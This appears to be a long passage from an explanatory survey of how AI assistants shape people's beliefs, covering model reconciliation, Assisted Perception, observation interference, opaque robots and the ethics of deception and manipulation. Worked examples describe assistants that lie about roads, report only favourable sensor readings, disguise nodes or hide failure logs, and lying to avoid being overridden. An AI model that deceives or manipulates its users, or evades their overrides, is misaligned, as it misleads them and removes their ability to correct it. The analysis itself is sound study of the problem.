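An assistant could also just tell the person how accurate the sensor is. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a "model reconciliation problem", in which the assistant searches for the corrections to a person's model that would make its plan look best to that person.

Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving. A person who doesn't know this will think tucking wastes time. The shortest complete explanation is that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked. This is enough to make the plan look best, even though the person still doesn't know that the robot also has to crouch. If they find that out later, the plan will look wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm also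 lowers the body. The researchers therefore define a second, sometimes longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

Researchers tested a method of searching for explanations by deleting random parts of a robot's model to represent what a person didn't know. When the robot's and person's models differed in ten ways, the shortest explanation contained two or three corrections in a block-stacking task and one or two in a rover task. In a delivery task with five differences, it contained four or five. The search in the block-stacking task took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

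A follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested these explanations with people. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, a robot moved through a damaged building, and the person's map didn't show which paths were now blocked or open. First, 22 people explained the robot's route to someone with an outdated map. Those with no limit usually corrected everything, while those asked to be brief mostly gave the shortest complete explanation. Then 27 other people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They could ask for map corrections for a small points penalty, and those who did were usually right. The study had no comparison group that received no explanation.

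The study also shows that a robot can take better routes if it explains itself instead of doing what the person expects. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5, and explaining them took about 2.5 corrections to the person's map. Routes that looked best on the person's map needed no explanation but had an average cost of 16. These averages come from different sets of problems, so some of the difference may be due to the maps. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route matched their map, perhaps because they weren't sure of their own planning.

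For the rover, the whole explanation could be "This sensor is right 95% of the time at this distance." A person who believed this would need only one reading to reach 95% confidence. If they didn't believe it, the assistant could measure a few rocks from a distance and then drive over to check them. This would take time but would help with every later rock.

In both papers, model reconciliation depends on the assistant already knowing the person's model, and the 2017 paper also assumes that the person can plan as well as the assistant. Someone with limited foresight might accept every correction and still not see why the plan is best. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes how an assistant that doesn't know the person's exact model can look for an explanation that works for several possible ones. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in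 Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot fully knows the person's model, and instead uses a language model to guess from the person's question what they have misunderstood.

The assistant may also be wrong. Theorem 6.4 assumes that the assistant is correct, but if the sensor were right only 55% of the time, persuading the person to trust it would pass the assistant's mistake on to them. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by letting the person and the robot correct each other in conversation.

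### Changing what the person sees

Explanation changes how a person interprets evidence. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) instead change the evidence the person sees. Their assistant estimates the state of the world, predicts what the person would believe after seeing each possible display, and chooses the display that would bring the person's belief closest to its own estimate. It can do this without knowing the person's goal.

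The assistant needs a model of how the person forms beliefs. When it has to learn one, it looks back at the person's earlier attempts whose goals it has since been told. It assumes the person acted sensibly given their beliefs, and estimates which way of interpreting the evidence would explain what they did.

Twelve people tried the method on four tasks:

| Task | The person's difficulty | What the assistant did | Result |
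|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Saw one row of pixels at a time | Showed the most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
| Driving in a video game | The picture kept freezing for a moment | Replaced frozen frames with predictions of the current view | Significantly better driving |
| Finding a location on a grid | Some objects were missing from their map | Mentioned distinctive objects that were on the map | Reached the goal significantly faster |
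| Landing a spacecraft | Seemed to underestimate its tilt | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Kept the craft significantly more level |

In the last two tasks, people always used the trained assistant after trying the task without it, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues argue against this explanation because performance improved sharply when the assistant was introduced.

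Better performance doesn't prove that people's beliefs became more accurate, and the researchers had no way to measure those beliefs directly. They could measure beliefs in a simulation of people navigating a house. There, the assistant raised the typical probability that the simulated people assigned to their true location from about 0.18 to 0.49, and the share who reached their goal from 73% to 100%. But the assistant already knew exactly how the simulated people formed beliefs.

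In the first and third tasks, the assistant showed true information and chose only which parts to show. In the driving task it showed a guess about the present, and in the landing task it deliberately showed a false angle. For example, if a player perceives only 60% of the displayed tilt and the craft is tilted by 10 degrees, the assistant shows 16.7 degrees so that the player perceives 10. A player who learned to read the indicator accurately would think the craft was tilted by 16.7 degrees. Reddy and colleagues report that people tended to perform better as they adapted to the assistant, but the assistant would still need to detect when a person's bias had changed.

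### What the cost leaves out

In Çelikok and colleagues' analysis, the downside of aligning beliefs is the time and effort it takes. The assistant's objective includes the results of the task and any penalties for being overridden. The person's beliefs matter only because they affect what the person will allow the assistant to do.

Suppose the rover's assistant could take 15 readings or just claim to have taken them. If the person believed the claim, lying would convince them just as well and take 15 fewer steps. Çelikok and colleagues don't give their assistant this option, but a real assistant that summarises evidence would have it. Nothing in the objective would favour honesty, or stop the assistant from convincing the person of something false if that made them accept a plan the assistant rated more highly.

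The other two methods restrict the assistant in different ways:

| Method | What the assistant minimises | Can it present something false? | Can it leave the person with a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation | The number of corrections | No, because of a separate rule | Yes, if the belief doesn't affect how the plan looks |
| Assisted Perception | The belief gap | Yes | Yes, but only if no available display would correct it or the assistant is mistaken |

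In model reconciliation, every correction has to agree with the assistant's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule the assistant could deceive people, which would raise serious ethical concerns. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) asked people to imagine taking part in a rescue after an earthquake. A teammate with an old map wonders why they are taking a roundabout route, which they need because rubble blocks the way in several places. A made-up explanation could be shorter than an honest one, which has to mention every blockage, so an assistant could have a reason to deceive.

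In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) trained AI agents in games where players have secret roles. The agents received no separate reward for honesty or deception, and learned to influence other players' beliefs in whatever way improved their results. The method can make an agent hide its role from opponents or reveal it to allies. An assistant that shares a person's goals has less reason to deceive them than an opponent does, but it may still do so if a false belief would lead the person to accept a good plan sooner.

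## When hiding information helps the person

Persuading someone takes time, but if sharing information required no time or other resources, an assistant would have no reason to withhold any from a rational person who decides alone. This result is a theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, attributes the best-known proof to I. J. Good in 1967 and finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), unpublished for decades, contains another early proof.

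The argument is short. Whatever the person would have chosen without the information, they can still choose after getting it. For each possible finding e, their best choice is therefore at least as good as that one, so

Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max Σ P(e) × E[U(a) | e],

where each maximum is over the available actions a. The left side is the expected utility of looking before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without looking.

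Emmons and colleagues give an example in which an assistant installs CUDA, software that lets programs use graphics chips, on a machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The programmer can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the programmer does nothing. With a log, the programmer runs it only if the installation worked, which raises the average to 0.5. An assistant that shares the programmer's goals will therefore turn logging on, even though this exposes its failures.

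The theorem is about one person who always picks the best option given their beliefs. Emmons and colleagues studied cases with two agents, or with a person who makes mistakes. They found three reasons why an assistant with exactly the person's goals might still hide information.

### What counts as interference

An assistant's action is observation interference if another action would have given the person a more informative observation, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One observation is more informative than another if somebody who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first, for example by crossing out lines or adding noise, but could not produce the first from the second. Because the effects must be the same, the definition excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as fixing a bug first and reporting it later.

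A second definition of interference applies to the assistant's whole policy and assumes that the person knows that policy. It can give a different answer from the first. Suppose a display shows a random number below zero when it is cold and above zero when it is warm, and an assistant that can estimate the temperature well replaces the number with its estimate in degrees. Under the first definition, the single action "show 12" is interference, because a display that always showed 12 would reveal nothing about the temperature. Under the second, the policy is not interference, because a person who knows it learns more from the estimate than from the original number.

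Doing nothing can also be interference at the policy level. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked could try the handle where the person can see. If it doesn't, the door is still locked, but the person misses a chance to find out.

### Passing on what the assistant knows

A programmer asks for a list of the CUDA versions they can install. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones work but can only remove versions from the list, so its best policy is to remove the ones that won't work. If five versions are available and two of them work, a programmer who picks at random from all five succeeds 40% of the time. With the filtered list they always succeed, even if they don't know the assistant filtered it.

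Each removal is interference at the level of actions, and every optimal pair of policies in this game includes such removals. The removals are not interference at the level of policies, because a programmer who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the filtered list which versions work. Emmons and colleagues proved that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without policy-level interference, which extends the classical theorem from one decision-maker to a team of two.

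Emmons and colleagues also proved that the assistant never needs to interfere, even at the level of actions, if it has no private information. If hiding something would lead to a good result, the assistant can show it instead, because a rational person who knows everything the assistant knows can work out what it would have hidden and act as if they had never seen it. The same holds if the assistant has private information but can send the person unlimited free messages. Real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so they expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

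In *Auditable Bits or Covert Influence?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota worked out how much an assistant has to communicate if the rules forbid interference. In the one-shot games they studied, it needs enough different messages to distinguish any two pieces of private knowledge that call for different actions. If all ten versions were available and exactly one worked, that would take ten messages, or four bits. They also showed that checking one display at a time may not reveal hidden communication. In some of their games, every display the assistant could choose was less informative than the approved one, yet the person could learn everything they needed from which display it chose.

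Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that extra information or communication never lowers the expected reward that the person and the assistant share. But adding a limited communication channel can make an optimal assistant defer less often to the person about whether to switch it off.

### Finding out what the person wants

The second reason for interference arises when the assistant doesn't yet know what the person prefers. For example, a programmer is choosing between two computers, or nodes, in a cluster. They care a lot about whether a node has fast graphics chips (GPUs) or fast ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether AMD or Intel made the processors. The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for them.

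Sometimes both nodes on offer are CPU nodes, so the programmer's choice shows only whether they prefer AMD or Intel. The assistant can then disguise one of them as a GPU node and see which the programmer picks. In Emmons and colleagues' version, getting the right kind of processor now is worth 1, and getting the right kind of node later is worth 10. If each preference is equally likely, the totals are:

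| What the assistant does | Value now | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the true choice, then guesses | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguises one node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Asks the programmer | 1 | 10 | 11, minus the cost of asking |

The disguise lowers the value of the first choice because the programmer no longer sees which node has the processor they like. It counts as interference at both levels, since it makes two different situations look the same. It also shows the programmer a machine that doesn't exist, which goes further than leaving versions off a list.

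The programmer and the assistant can play optimally without the disguise. They could agree on a code in which choosing the first node means "I prefer GPUs", and this would also be worth 10.5. But Emmons and colleagues find it implausible that people would use their choices as a code instead of taking the node they like. They proved that if the person won't use a code, the assistant has to interfere to get the best result in this game. It doesn't have to if the two can send each other messages without lowering the payoff.

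Emmons and colleagues defend the example by arguing that an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about each one. This defence is weak here because a single question about GPUs would settle the matter. By these figures, the disguise is better than asking only if the question lowers the programmer's payoff by more than 0.5.

### Making a choice simpler

The third reason applies even when neither side has private information. For example, a person has to run a command with one of two flags, which are settings that change what a command does. Each flag is equally likely to be the better one. The better flag is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse flag is worth 0. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that names the better flag but doesn't give its value. After reading the summary, the person expects the better flag to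 be worth 4.

Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann choice rule with k = 1. If one flag is better by D, they choose it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D)).

| What the person reads | Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better flag | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the difference is large | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the difference is small | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

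The two manual cases are equally likely, so the manual is worth (6.99 + 0.73)/2, or about 3.86. The summary is worth 0.07 more. It makes the person about 20 times as likely to make the more serious mistake, but that mistake remains rare, and the summary reduces the chance of the less serious one from 27% to 2%.

In the example from Emmons and colleagues, the person does worse with the long manual only because the Boltzmann rule produces more errors when the options are closer in value. Under that rule, a person who knows that the difference is small can't behave as if it were 4, whereas a rational person could ignore the exact figures. Emmons and colleagues say instead that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length, and the person in it reads both documents perfectly.

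The result also depends on how reliable the person is:

| k | Summary | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.26 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 1.3 | 3.98 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

The manual is better for anyone with k below about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues proved that, for any decision, full information is never worse if k is low enough. A very unreliable person chooses the better flag with probability of roughly 1/2 + kD/4, so their expected utility is roughly D/2 + kD²/4. The D² term arises because the person responds more strongly when more is at stake. The manual doesn't change the average of D, but it raises the average of D² from 16 to 25. For people with a high k, hiding the size of the difference is better, provided that the hidden information would never change which option is best.

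Simplifying the choice therefore helps fairly reliable people and harms unreliable ones, the opposite of what an assistant might assume. The summary's advantage over the manual is at most about 0.09, near k = 1.3, but its disadvantage reaches about 0.34, near k = 0.25, so an assistant unsure of the person's k would often do better to show the manual.

### Do people make mistakes in this way?

There is good evidence that people make more errors when the options are close in value to them. According to *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, across a wide variety of tasks, people choose more consistently when they prefer one option more strongly. In an experiment reported in *The formation of preference in risky choice*, people tended to choose the lottery with the higher expected value, and they decided faster when the difference was larger.

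But those people had to work out for themselves which lottery was better. When one lottery had both a larger prize and a higher probability, they chose it 97% of the time. A person who has read in the manual that one flag is worth 1 and the other 0 also has nothing to work out, so an error rate of 27% seems too high. They might still be careless because little is at stake, but that would have to be tested separately.

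The summary has no advantage under a different model of error. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* uses a "trembling hand" model, in which people choose at random with a fixed probability, however much the options differ. If that probability is 10%, the person chooses the better flag 95% of the time after reading either document, so each document is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8.

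Even with the Boltzmann rule, the gain from hiding information can be tiny. Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Less Rational, More Transparent* with two options, only one of which is worth anything. The first is worth 5 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 1/4; otherwise, the second is worth 4. For a person with k = ln 2 (about 0.69), hiding whether the first option is worth 5 or 3 raises expected utility from 3.761 to 3.765.

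However, Feng and colleagues' main result is a proof that a self-interested platform should give less rational users at least as much information as more rational ones. They studied platforms that decide which products get a quality badge and want users to buy. If users are fully rational, the platform does best by giving the badge to so many products that a user who sees it is only just willing to buy. But a Boltzmann user who is indifferent buys only half the time, so the platform does better with a more selective badge, which tells users more.

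Another argument for hiding information doesn't depend on the Boltzmann rule. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, consider a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam. Each answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain", and the student can respond with anything in between. Attention takes effort, so the student may ignore some of what the teacher provides. When it takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some true or false statements as uncertain. When it takes more, the teacher should present only one side of some uncertain statements. Removing some distinctions leads the student to focus more on those that matter most for the score. With only two possible answers, hiding information never helps.

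The teacher cares only about the exam score, while the student also cares about the effort. The student can always ignore information, so having more of it can't leave them worse off by their own measure. Withholding information raises their score by making them work harder than they would have chosen to. An assistant that weighed the person's effort as well as their results would have no reason to withhold it.

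### Why no theorem covers the person who errs

| Reason for hiding | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Passing on private knowledge | The assistant has no private information, or can send free messages |
| Finding out preferences | The person plays optimally and the assistant has no private information, or both can send free messages |
| Making a choice simpler | Nothing that Emmons and colleagues proved |

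The proofs for the first two rows assume a person who can ignore extra information when necessary. A Boltzmann person can't do that. Free communication doesn't help them either, because the extra information causes their errors. Emmons and colleagues proved that for every positive k there is a game in which the assistant's best policy interferes even though neither side has private information. The flag example is enough to prove this, since halving k has the same effect on choices as halving all the rewards. The theorem doesn't show that such games are common.

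### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a person chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees only the first quality and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide up to four products. Its best strategy is to hide those with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

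They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant could see the second quality of two products, the best number to hide depended on how reliable the person was. The expected values for the two extreme kinds of person follow from the rules of the game:

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the highest quality they see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
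| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If a person chooses at random, the assistant should hide every product except the one it rates highest, in effect making the choice itself. If the person chooses reliably, it should hide just one, because each hidden product also wastes some of what the person knows. In a second set of simulations, hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no private information, and the more private information it had, the more it was worth hiding.

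Hiding information helps here because the assistant has no other way to share what it knows. If it could show the person the second quality, a reliable person would do even better. The simulation therefore measures the first reason for interference more than the third. Emmons and colleagues left tests with real people for future work.

### Robots that don't reveal what they can do

In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) tested a related kind of hiding with people. They studied robots that share a person's goals but may be "capable" or "confused", and the person doesn't know which. They call a robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief about it whichever kind it is.

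In the simplest example, a person and a robot have five moves to reach a near block worth 1 or a far block worth 2. The robot is either capable or confused, and a confused robot can only move towards the near block. The person starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. From one starting position, the best plan is for both kinds of robot to head for the near block, so the person never learns that a capable robot could have gone further.

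This depends on how fast the person learns. Someone who could identify the robot from a single move could step towards the far block first, see what the robot did, and still have time to reach either block. That would be worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, instead of 1. In simulations, opacity was best from more starting positions when the interaction was shorter, the person learned more slowly, or they forgot what they had learned after each step.

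Sagheb and colleagues then compared opaque robots with transparent ones, which were rewarded for revealing what kind they were. In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car for three moves at a time, and scored significantly higher with the opaque partner. In a second study, 13 people took turns with a robot arm to build towers of six blocks. When the robot was transparent, they could tell which kind it was 75% of the time, compared with 48% when it was opaque, about the same as guessing. They again scored higher with the opaque robot. People in both studies liked the two about equally.

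The researchers had chosen tasks where their model predicted that opacity would help, so the studies show that the prediction can hold for real people, but not how often it does. The scoring in the tower task also helped the opaque robot. Each pair of matching blocks earned 0.5 and each mismatch lost 0.5, while a tall block added only 0.1. People had to choose before the robot did, and the opaque robot picked the same blocks whichever kind it was, so it may have been easier to match. These robots made no special effort to reveal what they could do, but they didn't tamper with anything the person saw.

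### When the person doesn't know the policy

Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" rather than "deception" because they proved that a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Interference leaves such a person less certain but not systematically wrong. The result also holds if the person only knows the right probabilities for the policies the assistant might have. If the policy changes between rounds, they need to know how it changes.

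Hiding information can mislead a person who doesn't know when the assistant hides it. Suppose a CUDA installation works 80% of the time, and an assistant shows the log after a success but leaves the screen blank after a failure. A programmer who knows this policy can tell from a blank screen that the installation failed, and doesn't run the experiment. A programmer who thinks logging is switched off still believes there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. If running the experiment gains them 1 when the installation worked and loses them 2 when it failed, they expect to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so they run it and lose 2.

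The filtered list is less dangerous, because a programmer who takes it at face value still makes the right choice. But unless they know how the list was filtered, they may wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable. That does no harm in a game that ends with the installation. In real work, they might tell a colleague that a version has been withdrawn, or never consider updating the other software so that they could use that version.

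People will rarely know an assistant's policy in the way the proof requires, because the policy covers everything the assistant might do in every situation. A boundedly rational person who did know it might still be unable to work out what each observation implied. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could reveal when they are interfering and let users override it. For example, the assistant could add a note under the filtered list that three more versions are available but won't work with the installed software. The programmer would then learn everything the filter was meant to convey, without being left with a false belief. A link from the summary to the manual would do the same for the person choosing a flag, though at k = 1 they would lose about 0.07 on average by reading the manual.

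## When it is wrong to shape a person's beliefs in order to help them

The results on observation interference show that hiding information can leave a person better off, but they don't establish whether an assistant is entitled to do it. A programmer who learned that one of the nodes they were offered never existed might object to being misled, even though it got them the right machine.

Any assistant that models its user raises this question, because knowing how someone thinks is as useful for misleading them as for helping them. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind model reconciliation, says in ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) that "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it". For example, an assistant that knows how quickly a person forgets can time its reminders well, but it can also predict which false statements the person won't be able to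 check against their memory.

### Five kinds of influence

| Kind | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives the person true, relevant evidence or reasons that they can weigh | "Two of the 40 tests fail, both in the login code" |
| Framing | Chooses among accurate ways to present the same facts | "38 of the 40 tests pass" |
| Nudging | Arranges or presents the options so that people predictably choose differently, with every option still open and the incentives much the same | Makes "review before merging" the default |
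| Deceiving | Causes or prolongs a false belief | "All the tests pass" |
| Manipulating | Tricks or pressures the person, or gets around their reasoning (philosophers disagree about the definition) | Keeps mentioning the programmer's last mistake until they give in |

The term "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Some nudges only inform and many work by framing, so nudging overlaps with both informing and framing. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), Robert Noggle describes a surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation. Patients seem more likely to agree if told that 90% of people survive it than if told that 10% die.

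Some defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to frame the information one way or the other, so nobody can object to the choice. Noggle compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. A coding assistant likewise has to mention either the passed or the failed tests first. If it has learned that a programmer panics at the word "fail" and words its report accordingly, the need to choose some wording doesn't justify that choice. Giving both numbers would avoid most of the problem.

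Manipulation is harder to define. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The parameters an assistant uses to model a person's cognitive limits amount to a list of such weaknesses. But most people would also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those happen in the open. And not every appeal to emotion is manipulative, since few people object to graphic warnings about smoking.

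On Noggle's own account, published in 2025, manipulation is influence that works by causing a mistake. The person may acquire a false belief or an unfounded fear, pay too much attention to something minor, or give in against their better judgement. The definition covers both trickery and nagging.

The two accounts can differ on help that is secret but leads to a good choice. Suppose an assistant predicts that a programmer will pick whatever is at the top of a list, and quietly puts the safest patch there. This is manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, because the influence is hidden and exploits a weakness. Under Noggle's account, it is manipulation only if picking the right patch because of its position counts as a mistake. The philosopher Massimo Renzo would say it can, because he thinks someone can be manipulated into doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

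### What makes something deceptive

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whereas deception depends on what the listener ends up believing. An assistant can therefore deceive someone with true statements. A false display can also make a person's belief more accurate, as the exaggerated tilt indicator was meant to do.

Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Some writers exclude honest mistakes, while others include cases where the speaker merely lets someone go on believing something false (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*). In 2023, the computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and co-workers proposed a formal definition that requires intent. Roughly, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that the agent itself doesn't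 believe. A program can meet this condition without humanlike motives, as long as the effect on the person's belief is part of the reason it selected the action.

This still leaves out a program that misleads people as a side effect. Noggle gives the example of an algorithm that tries many versions of a web page and keeps whichever ones make people buy more. It may select features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The philosopher Michael Klenk answers that manipulation can consist of not caring whether an influence gives people good reasons. This account suits assistants well because a designer can check for that indifference. An assistant whose objective counts only task results and override penalties is indifferent in this sense.

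*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Carroll et al., 2024) measures deception by its effect on the listener. It compares the reward the listener can expect after hearing the speaker with the reward they could have expected by acting on their earlier beliefs. The speaker counts as deceptive if the conversation leaves the listener worse off, and as "altruistic" if it leaves them better off.

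Whether a lie counts as altruistic or deceptive depends on what the reward measures. Suppose a car falsely tells its passenger that the road past the doughnut shop is closed, so the passenger eats a meal worth 10 at the café instead of a doughnut worth 4. The lie is altruistic if the reward measures results, since the passenger gains 6, but deceptive if it measures the accuracy of the passenger's beliefs, since their probability that the road is open may have fallen from 0.99 to 0.05.

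To find out which measure matches ordinary judgement, the researchers had 50 people rate how deceptive speakers were in three settings.

| Setting | Correlation with harm to results | Correlation with harm to beliefs | Correlation with both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Giving nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

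In every setting, people's ratings followed the harm to beliefs more closely than the harm to results. This suggests that most people would call the road closure deceptive even though it helped, but it doesn't show that they would call it wrong.

### Six ways to win a person's agreement

In both the rover example and the doughnut example, the assistant could try to get its way by several methods.

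| What the assistant does | Does it say anything false? | Does it leave a false belief? | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the measurement and reports every reading | No | No | Informing |
| Reports only the favourable readings | No | Yes | Deceiving |
| Overstates the sensor's accuracy | Yes | Yes | Deceiving, by lying |
| Takes the detour and explains why | No | No | Informing, and changing the situation |
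| Takes the detour without explaining | No | Perhaps | Changing the situation, and deceiving if it hides the purpose |
| Says that the road is closed | Yes | Yes | Deceiving, by lying |

Repeated measurements inform a person only if each reading could have come out differently. If dust on a sensor's lens makes every reading "good", the fifteenth adds nothing to the first, but a person who assumes the sensor's errors are independent will still find all 15 convincing. An assistant that knew about the dust and kept measuring would be deceiving that person, even if it reported each reading accurately. An assistant that asked ten times for permission to skip a rock would be nagging, because repeating a request adds no evidence.

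Selective reporting can make a person confident of a claim whether or not it is true. Suppose the sensor really is right only 55% of the time, as the person believes, and the rock is bad. In 33 readings, the assistant can expect about 15 "good" ones and 18 "bad" ones. Someone who saw them all would put the probability that the rock is good at 0.35. Someone who saw only the 15 "good" ones, and thought they were the only readings, would put it at 0.95. If the rock were good, the assistant would need about 27 readings to collect the same 15. The person would see identical evidence in both cases, so they couldn't use it to judge whether the rock is good. The assistant may be sure that the rock is good and regard the missing readings as noise, but the person has no way to find out if the assistant is wrong.

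Overstating the sensor's accuracy does less damage at first. Suppose half of all rocks are bad, the sensor is right 95% of the time, and the assistant claims 99%. A person who wants to be 98% sure before collecting a rock will stop after one "good" reading, though the true figure would have led them to ask for a second. This saves one reading per rock, but about five in every hundred rocks with a "good" reading will be bad, when the person expects one.

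The detour differs because it changes the road ahead of the passenger without changing what they believe about it. Noggle discusses a similar contrast in an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer takes him to the ward, where the psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man tampers with the officer's beliefs, but he influences the psychiatrist only by changing her options.

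A passenger on the detour is in the psychiatrist's position, with the advantage that they can take the wheel. But changing someone's surroundings can also deceive them. If the car chose a detour that began beside roadworks so that the passenger would assume the roadworks were the reason, it would be hiding its purpose as surely as if it had lied. The same is true if the car answers evasively when the passenger asks why they have turned off. An unexplained detour may not deceive a passenger who neither asks nor cares.

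The lie about the road closure changes the outcome only for passengers who would otherwise have refused the detour. If overriding the detour is burdensome enough that a passenger would allow it anyway, the lie achieves nothing. Otherwise, the passenger would have refused, and the lie prevents this by making the direct route seem impossible.

### The argument from benefit

Someone who wanted to defend hidden influence could argue as follows:

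1. The passenger wants to eat at the café.
2. A limit in how they think will stop them.
3. The influence will get them to the café.
4. No open method would work as well.
5. An assistant may influence a person in whatever way best serves that person's own goals.
6. Therefore, the assistant may use the influence even if it has to hide it.

The first four premises show only that the influence would be useful. The fifth is easy to overlook because the first four seem sufficient without it.

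### Which of the passenger's preferences count

The passenger wants the café when they set out and a doughnut when they reach the shop. The argument assumes that the earlier preference is the real one. The passenger holds it for most of the journey, but holding a preference for longer doesn't make it the real one. A person can plan a wedding for a year and be right to call it off on the morning of the ceremony. The passenger's diet might also have been too strict, in which case stopping for a doughnut was the more sensible choice.

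Prior consent can resolve this conflict, because it lets the passenger decide which preference should take priority. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The passenger that Çelikok and colleagues describe did something milder when they recruited the assistant to help them eat healthily and asked it to drive them to the nearest vegan restaurant. This is good evidence that they want help with temptation, which justifies a detour much better than a driver's own disapproval of doughnuts would.

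Agreeing to a goal doesn't mean agreeing to every way of reaching it. A passenger who asks their car for help with healthy eating has plausibly agreed to let it choose the route, but not obviously to let it lie about the roads. They could permit lies too, for example by saying, "Tell me whatever you have to." The lies could still work, because the passenger wouldn't know which statements were false. But they would then have reason to doubt everything the car said about the roads, including warnings of real danger.

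People also need a way to withdraw their consent. Ulysses' crew could safely ignore him because the danger would pass within hours and he had told them exactly what he would ask for. An assistant that refused to stop at the doughnut shop might be ignoring a passenger who had just seen a friend inside. The right to override at any time protects against this, but it also lets a tempted passenger give in. A passenger who wants firmer help could choose in advance how hard overriding should be, for example by setting a two-minute wait before the car will stop for doughnuts. Overriding would then be harder, but only in a way the passenger knew about and had chosen.

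### Who decides that the assistant is right

The second and third premises depend on the assistant's model of the passenger and the world. Even the designer may not know the correct model of the task, so nobody can look up whether the assistant's model is better than the person's. In the reversed experiment by Çelikok and colleagues, overrides kept a mistaken assistant from acting on its errors. An assistant that could avoid overrides by lying would lose that correction when it was mistaken.

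*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) raises the same concern about lies told for a team's benefit. Even a machine with better sensors than its human teammates may rely on a faulty reading or outdated information, or overlook something. Its lie can then cause unexpected harm.

This gives a reason to prefer open methods even if only results matter. Suppose that, left alone, the passenger will stop for a doughnut, and that reaching the place they really prefer is worth 6 more than reaching the other. The assistant thinks they prefer the café with probability p. If it lies, it gains 6 when it is right and loses 6 when it is wrong, for an average of 12p − 6. If it openly offers the detour, a passenger who prefers doughnuts refuses, and one who prefers the café accepts with probability a, for an average gain of 6pa. The lie does better only if

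p > 1/(2 − a).

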